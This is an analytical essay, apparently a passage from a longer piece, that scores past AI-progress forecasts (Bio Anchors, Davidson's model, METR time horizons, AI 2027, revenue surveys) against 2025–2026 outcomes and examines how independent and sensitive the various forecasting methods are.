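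Low probabilities are also hard to score. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. If it doesn't happen, there will be hardly any reason to trust a forecaster who had said 1% over Cotra, because she gave the actual outcome a 90% chance and the other forecaster would have given it 99%.

Errors in dollars, hours and FLOP are easier to compare as time. If a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast that was too low is behind by

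lag = ln(A / P) / ln(g)

where A is the actual value, P is the predicted value and g is the yearly growth the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster expects a company's revenue to double in a year to $20 billion, and it reaches $40 billion. Her own trend would have reached $40 billion a year later, so she is a year behind.

### Compute grew faster than the models assumed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. He finds that both forecasters came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing. They did not account for companies running each training job for longer, and they underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year against Epoch's figure of about 200%. Overall, he says, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

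John Crox, whose analysis Alexander draws on, gives different totals. He puts Davidson's assumption at about 2.5-fold and Epoch's figure at about 12-fold. The two high figures differ because Alexander has physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while Crox has it growing four- to fivefold. Both include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

The low figures are harder to reconcile. Alexander's 3.6 may be a mistake, because his essay gives the same number for Epoch's physical compute alone. Cotra's template settings combine to give growth of about 2.6-fold a year, close to Crox's figure for Davidson. A figure near 3.6 fits only the early years of Cotra's forecast. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips and a 30% yearly gain from algorithms, that gives about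 3.8-fold a year.

The choice matters a lot when compute has to grow by many orders of magnitude. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and twelve orders of magnitude more is 10³⁵, slightly above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Basis | Years to climb twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached, from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's assumption, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
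| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch's data, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Epoch's data, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

The slowest rate gives almost exactly Cotra's published median, and the fastest gives a date close to what many forecasters now predict. At the rate Davidson assumed, the growth that Epoch's data show over five years would have taken more than 13.

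Alexander blames algorithmic progress for most of the error, which is a fair account of Cotra's forecast but less so of Davidson's. By a rough calculation, Davidson's original settings had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improving about 1.3-fold. Epoch's figures for both are more than twice as high, so Davidson's two errors were about equally large.

Cotra overestimated spending on training runs, which partly offset her error on algorithms. Her figure of $20 million for 2020 was reasonable, since GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and she thought unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones. She then expected $80 million by the end of 2021, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. Her forecast of a billion-dollar run in 2025 was probably also too early, since Cottier and colleagues' trend passes that level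 around 2027.

Epoch's growth rates may not hold either. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it calls this estimate extremely uncertain. If physical compute stopped growing in 2025 but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ around 2039 instead of 2032.

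### What moved Davidson's date

In early 2025 Crox put newer data into Davidson's model, and its forecast for full automation of the economy moved from around 2040 to about 2030. The 2040 figure is the default date in the model's interactive version and is a little earlier than Davidson's published median.

Alexander attributes the whole shift to Epoch's numbers. Crox in fact made two changes, and he reported the effect of each separately:

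| Version of the model | Full automation |
| --- | --- |
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure averages Crox's central scenario with faster and slower ones, some of which assumed that spending growth would slow. The central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

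The growth rates came from data, but the lower requirement depends on Crox's guess that models from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. He estimated that these models had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so Crox calculated a requirement of about 2 × 10³², nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶. The calculation fails if the late-2024 models could not automate any of those tasks without close supervision, because it extrapolates from the share they could automate.

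*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says that the hard part of Cotra's work was estimating how much compute transformative AI needs, and that she got it seriously wrong. Her growth rates were wrong, but her compute estimate can't be checked yet because nobody has built transformative AI. Crox's lower estimate is a reason to doubt hers, but it depends on his own guess.

Crox's forecasts are nearly two years old, so they can be checked the same way. In his aggressive scenario, models would match or beat people on nearly every benchmark from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model at that time scored 40.7% on FrontierMath. The scenario also included full automation by the end of 2026, which now looks impossible.

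His central scenario has done better. He expected leading companies' revenue to rise 3- to 10-fold in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose about 4.8-fold. He also expected AI to be able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research work in August, a similar share if work supervised by a person counts as automated. But he also expected AI to cause mass layoffs in some industries in 2026, and researchers have found no widespread displacement.

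### Task horizons outran the trend

Kwa and colleagues published their seven-month doubling time in March 2025. The best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. Extending the trend by a year gives

60 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 197 minutes

or about 3.3 hours in February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. On the original trend, models would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, so the forecast was 13 months behind after only 12.

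METR's measurement was very uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the forecast. Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024 onwards, which would have given a forecast of 5.9 hours, about half the central measurement but inside the interval. Forecasters who gave more weight to recent models did better, although at the time they had only a few such models to go on.

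Cotra knew about both trends when she made her predictions for 2026. The older trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a range of 15 to about 40. In early March, after Opus 4.6, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was already much too conservative. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

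The November reports of models finishing tasks that take a person a working week suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range, so her January forecast was too low. Her March forecast will probably turn out too high, because 40 hours is less than half of it and going from 40 to 100 hours takes about five months at the recent pace.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising about 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of December. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. Extending the index's trend in a straight line worked for most of the year, while the same method produced a time-horizon forecast that was out of date within weeks.

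### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027. Because the scenario contains dates and numbers, the group can grade it. They calculate a pace for each prediction, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

In their first grading of AI 2027, the forecasters found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

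The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, and a plain average over all 15 gives 75%, with a median of 84%. AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it considers compute a less direct sign of progress than what models can do. That seems reasonable, but the choice of method alone can change the result by about 20 points.

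The same is true of individual predictions. The group had forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score at that time was 74.5%, which the group graded as surprisingly slow progress. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used a score of 82% from late September and called the forecast remarkably close, three points short and a month late. The first score represents about a fifth of the gain the group had predicted, and the second about three-quarters.

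Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published chart, which contained an error.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the forecast, mostly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed.

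In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement came from removing old predictions, including the poor forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario's largest numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the survey the group used. The group also saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority, as the scenario had described for mid-2026.

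More recent data are mixed. The group's scenario had AI speeding up the company's software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate implies that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace about 1.8-fold, which is as high as the scenario or higher. But in a typical run of the April 2025 model, the 80% time horizon had reached about three working weeks by then. If the actual 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, almost four doublings below the forecast. The forecast could look accurate at the end of 2025 and then miss by this much because the model's curve steepens sharply in 2026.

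Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The scorecard states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes its grading harder to skew later.

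### Everyday tasks

In January 2026 Cotra also listed five concrete tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she checked these predictions with help from two AI models and reported the results on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | August verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | August verdict |
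| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
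| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The ambiguous case shows why such forecasts need careful wording. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked, but other people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

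She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Ten tasks is a small sample, and she notes that she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The successes are concentrated in mathematics and games, where a model can check whether it has succeeded. AI is still far from managing the wedding, which requires months of dealing with caterers and guests.

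### Revenue forecasts were too low

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, with Cotra placing third. The median forecast was that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. At the forecast growth rate of about 3.4-fold a year, revenue would have reached that level roughly six months later.

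Some of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Cotra predicted $17 billion, or 3.8 times the starting figure she was given. The same growth from the corrected base would have produced about $24 billion, which closes roughly half of the gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

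For December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion for the same three companies, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The $110 billion figure looks low too, because Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $47 billion in May and would reach about $107 billion by December even at 4.1-fold yearly growth.

The AI Futures Project's simple extrapolation has been closer. It gives about $38 billion for the leading company by mid-May, which is about two months behind Anthropic.

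### Growth forecasts have hardly been tested

Forecasts based on economy-wide growth have erred in the opposite direction. In the simplified version of Roodman's curve, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 9.5% in 2026, up from 7% in 2020. Actual growth is still about 3%. This doesn't support his date, though one slow decade can't rule out his full model.

Crox's 2030 date for full automation is also in tension with Davidson's model. In Davidson's median simulation, world output grows about 8% a year five years before full automation, so growth should have been near that level in 2025 if Crox's date is right. The comparison is loose because Crox's faster version compresses the change into fewer years. Still, the model's forecast of economic growth is probably unreliable for anyone who uses the 2030 date.

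At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years. So far, his estimate is consistent with both Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives and the Stanford tracker.

That is weak support, though, because his estimate implies less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, too little to detect in national statistics. Even a gain ten times as large would have been hard to detect by now if most of it came late in the decade. The executives in the same survey expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years alone. If that happens across the economy, it will exceed his ten-year limit.

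### What the panels got right and wrong

Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, on which a human expert scores 1, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and for Cybench, a test made from cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

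Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI links this underestimate to a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology.

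Half the survey's respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the other half, but were not detectably more or less accurate. This is the survey's most useful result for dating transformative AI, because it means that a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little help in deciding whose date to believe. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mainly about what high scores mean.

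An earlier panel greatly underestimated the growth of training costs. In summer 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked subject experts and superforecasters several questions that matched inputs to Cotra's model. The median forecast was that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million, and only 5% of forecasts were above about $250 million. GPT-4 probably cost half the median figure in 2022, and at Cottier and colleagues' growth rate the largest runs would have passed $100 million by 2023.

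The panel made its forecasts a few months before ChatGPT came out. But Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and GPT-3 had already persuaded many people that larger models were worth paying for. Combining the panel's figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms with Cotra's compute requirement moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Most of that shift comes from spending, the only input that Cotra overestimated and the panel greatly underestimated.

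### The record in one table

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Actual | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra (2020) | Cost of largest training run, 2025 | $1 billion | Trend reaches this around 2027 | Too high |
| Cotra and Davidson | Yearly gain from algorithms | About 1.3-fold | About 3-fold | Too low |
| Davidson (2023) | Yearly growth in effective compute | About 2.5-fold | About 12-fold | Too low |
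| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | Cost of largest training run, 2030 | About $100 million | Trend passed this by 2023 | Too low |
| Kwa and colleagues' trend (2025) | 50% time horizon, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | About 12 hours | Too low |
| Cotra (January 2026) | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Cotra (January 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 167 in September | Close so far |
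| AI Futures Project (2025) | Pace of AI 2027 | 100% | 65%, later 70–90% | Too fast |
| Survey of 421 (2025) | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Survey of 421 (2025) | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Survey of 421 (2025) | Revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Survey of 421 (2025) | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
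| Roodman (2020), simplified | World growth in 2026 | About 9.5% | About 3% | Too high |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Productivity gain over ten years | At most about 0.7% | No clear effect yet | Too early to tell |

Most of the forecasts that missed on compute, time horizons and revenue were too low, but these errors are not independent. One boom in AI investment raised all three, so a forecaster who always guessed high would have looked skilled. If spending levels off, the same approach will produce overestimates.

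Readers also hear mostly about forecasts that turned out to be accurate. *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo partly because his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 closely matches what happened, apart from some errors. That is impressive, but if 200 people had written such essays and each had a 2% chance of a close match by luck, about four would seem just as accurate. Nobody collected the essays that failed. The survey's respondents weren't a random sample either, since most heard about it through a newsletter and social media posts for people who follow AI.

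In 2020, Cotra knew of only two systematic attempts to measure algorithmic progress, so the need to study it was less clear then than it is now that progress is known to have been fast. Some readers suspect that she would have adjusted another number if this one had produced a date that seemed too early. Alexander thought this unlikely because most of her other inputs were about right, but nobody can check what she would have done. Forecasters could make their next forecasts easier to judge by publishing, before the results come in, which number they would change first and what evidence would make them change it.

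## What the methods predict on late-2026 data

The table below lists the latest version of each method and the milestone whose date it forecasts. The compute models start from data or settings for 2025 or earlier. The time-horizon rows start from about 40 hours at GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 and assume the horizon doubles every four months.

| Method | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
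| Cotra's template, with algorithms improving threefold a year | A developer can afford to train a transformative model | 2035 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| Davidson's model with Crox's inputs | Full automation of the economy | About 2030 |
| 50% time horizon | Tasks that take a person a working year | July 2028 |
| 80% time horizon | Tasks that take a person a working year | Spring 2029 |
| Revenue growing 4.1-fold a year | One company's revenue reaches $100 trillion | October 2031 |
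| Revenue tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index | Automated Coder, if it arrives at $1 trillion | October 2027 |
| Coding uplift, with Kokotajlo's August medians | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
| Growth in AI's research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher | July to September 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's November estimate | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 |
| Survey of 421 people (2025) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2030 |
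| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Full automation of all occupations | 2116 |

Most of the dates get later as the milestone gets broader. Automated programming and AI research fall between 2027 and 2029, most dates for wider automation fall in the 2030s, and the automation of every occupation comes last. But two rows contradict each other. An Automated Coder should arrive before a Superhuman AI Researcher, but the table lists the researcher in 2027 and the coder in 2028 by the uplift method. The uplift inputs date from August, before the forecasters changed their minds in November.

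### From August to November

In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median arrival dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070. By 10 November, all of them expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

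The main cause was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027.

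Kokotajlo's filtered simulations are a weak basis for a date. Fewer than 4% of the simulations can have passed the filter, and those came from a model under which the new evidence was unlikely. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

METR's estimate could also be too high. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it sped up progress about 1.3-fold, which is within the range Greenblatt expected for the year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that its index covers tasks that are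 easy to check. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The forecast based on research taste has a similar problem. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Models did badly in METR's November tests of research that a program can't score.

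Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much".

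### How the AI Futures Project weights its anchors

In August the AI Futures Project estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder using three "anchors", which are time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. Its model makes a separate forecast with each anchor and mixes the three using weights that each forecaster chooses. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 is 60% by uplift, 50% by time horizons and 40% by revenue, then weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 53%.

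All three forecasters give uplift the most weight. They think it has a clearer threshold and grows closer to exponentially with effective compute. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

A reader of the August update questioned whether the uplift threshold is clear. Uplift measures how much AI speeds up human programmers, but an Automated Coder has to work without them, and any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is zero. If AI makes programmers 20 times as fast, a job that took 20 hours takes them one. They may spend that hour on the one part of the job that AI can't do, in which case the company still needs them.

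### Is the agreement independent evidence?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates, and the match made him somewhat more confident.

He also found a fourth match. AI 2027 puts its coding milestone at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive after 28 months, in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

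The methods are much less independent than he suggests. Each anchor sets a level of effective compute, and the same projection converts each level into a date. If AI progressed at half the projected speed, all three predicted waits would double and the methods would still agree. Halstead notes that the data behind the projection had not been updated since December 2025.

The same people also chose the parameters for every anchor. The group accepts that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members tried to choose parameters before looking at results. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo's impressions of the same AI models probably influenced several of his guesses. He cut his time-horizon threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and his estimate of uplift also depends on how useful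 he thinks current models are.

Agreement between methods that tend to make the same errors adds little evidence. Suppose each of three methods typically misses by 18 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three typically misses by about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it misses by about 16, so adding the second and third methods barely improves the forecast.

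The three indicators haven't always moved together. In the first grading of AI 2027, uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level while revenue was at 80%, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Part of that gap arose because the forecasters revised their starting estimate for uplift. Revenue has since passed the level the scenario predicted. The dates forecast by the different methods agreed in August, after the forecasters had chosen new parameters for each method.

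The forecasters' disagreement is a better guide to the uncertainty. In August their medians were more than two years apart, even though they had the same data and the same model.

### Raising each threshold tenfold

Another reason the methods agree is that a large error in a threshold moves the forecast date only modestly. The table below shows the effect of raising one threshold in each method tenfold, with everything else unchanged.

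| Method | Threshold | Date | Date if the threshold is ten times higher | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective compute, growing 10.7-fold a year | 10³⁵ FLOP | 2032 | 2033 | 12 months |
| 50% time horizon, doubling every 4 months | One working year | July 2028 | August 2029 | 13 months |
| Revenue, with the index rising 14 points a year | $1 trillion | October 2027 | November 2028 | 13 months |
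| Coding uplift, gain doubling every 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 | October 2029 | 17 months |

Effective compute, time horizons and revenue all grow roughly tenfold a year under these assumptions, so a tenfold error in a threshold moves the predicted date by only about a year. The methods' similar dates are therefore weak evidence that their thresholds are right. If each quantity grew only twofold a year, the same error would move the date by 40 months, and the methods would probably stop agreeing.

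In practice, forecasters' thresholds do not all differ by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project's two uplift thresholds give dates less than four months apart, while the compute requirements of Crox and Davidson give dates about three and a half years apart at the growth rate in the table. By this comparison, uplift is the method least sensitive to the choice of threshold, unless the reader's objection is right and no level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

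Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on coding tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, a forecast based on the easily checked tasks would predict any given horizon about 17 months earlier than METR's trend does, and one based on the internal tasks would predict it four to six months later.

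### Why expert medians can be near 2050

The AI researchers' 2047 median covers every task people do, including plumbing and nursing, so an Automated Coder arriving in 2028 would not make that date less plausible. The survey also came before reasoning models and capable coding agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that AI experts underestimated progress over the past 18 months and that superforecasters underestimated it even more.

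The AI Futures Project's August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow development could accept every number in the model and still give a later date.

Some people doubt that automating AI research would speed up progress much. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its staff with AI but was short of chips might only double its pace, or might progress 10 or 20 times as fast. He also expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030, after which training compute can't grow as quickly.

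Others doubt that trends on clean tasks extend to messy ones. Wiblin describes an AI-managed café in Stockholm. The AI secured an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Nobody knows how much this kind of management improves when an AI is trained on checkable work. Naam adds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

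An expert can have a late median and still take early dates seriously. Suppose she sees a 40% chance that current trends produce the milestone by 2032, and a 60% chance that AI lacks some important ability, in which case every year from 2040 to 2080 is equally likely. Her median is about 2047. The two camps may therefore disagree mainly about how likely the trends are to continue.

### Which indicators would move first

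If AI research speeds up sharply in 2027, benchmark scores for unreleased models will probably show it first, as they did in 2026. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that the public had not seen, according to The Indian Express.

Coding uplift would also rise early, but staff polls measure it poorly. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Kokotajlo's August median forecasts don't reach an uplift of 12 until January 2028. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and they cover all of the employees' work, not just coding.

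Public benchmark scores would follow once companies released the models. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 28 points a year instead of 14, after about five months it would be six points above the old trend, or twice a three-point measurement error. Revenue would probably respond later, and its growth might slow for a while if companies moved chips from customers to research. World economic growth would respond last. Training compute might not change at all, since METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the 2026 acceleration.

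If progress plateaus instead, which indicator shows it first depends on the cause. A shortage of chips or money would appear first in investment plans, perhaps a year before models stopped improving at the expected pace. If researchers ran out of ways to improve models, private benchmark scores would flatten first. The public index would take longer to show a slowdown than a speed-up. If its growth halved to seven points a year, the score would take about ten months to fall six points below trend.

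Revenue could mislead forecasters for longer, because firms would still be adopting existing models. Coding uplift might also keep rising for a while as engineers learned to use their tools. Halstead suggests that uplift would slow early if technical skill kept improving but companies couldn't make AI's judgment and reliability improve as fast. World economic growth would give no signal, since AI has not yet raised it noticeably.

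Short runs of data can mislead in either future. In July 2026 Wiblin compared two versions of Anthropic's Mythos, two months apart, and thought progress had probably returned to its old pace after a single jump. He warned that two data points couldn't settle the question. Four months later METR, which had scores for unreleased models, reached the opposite conclusion.
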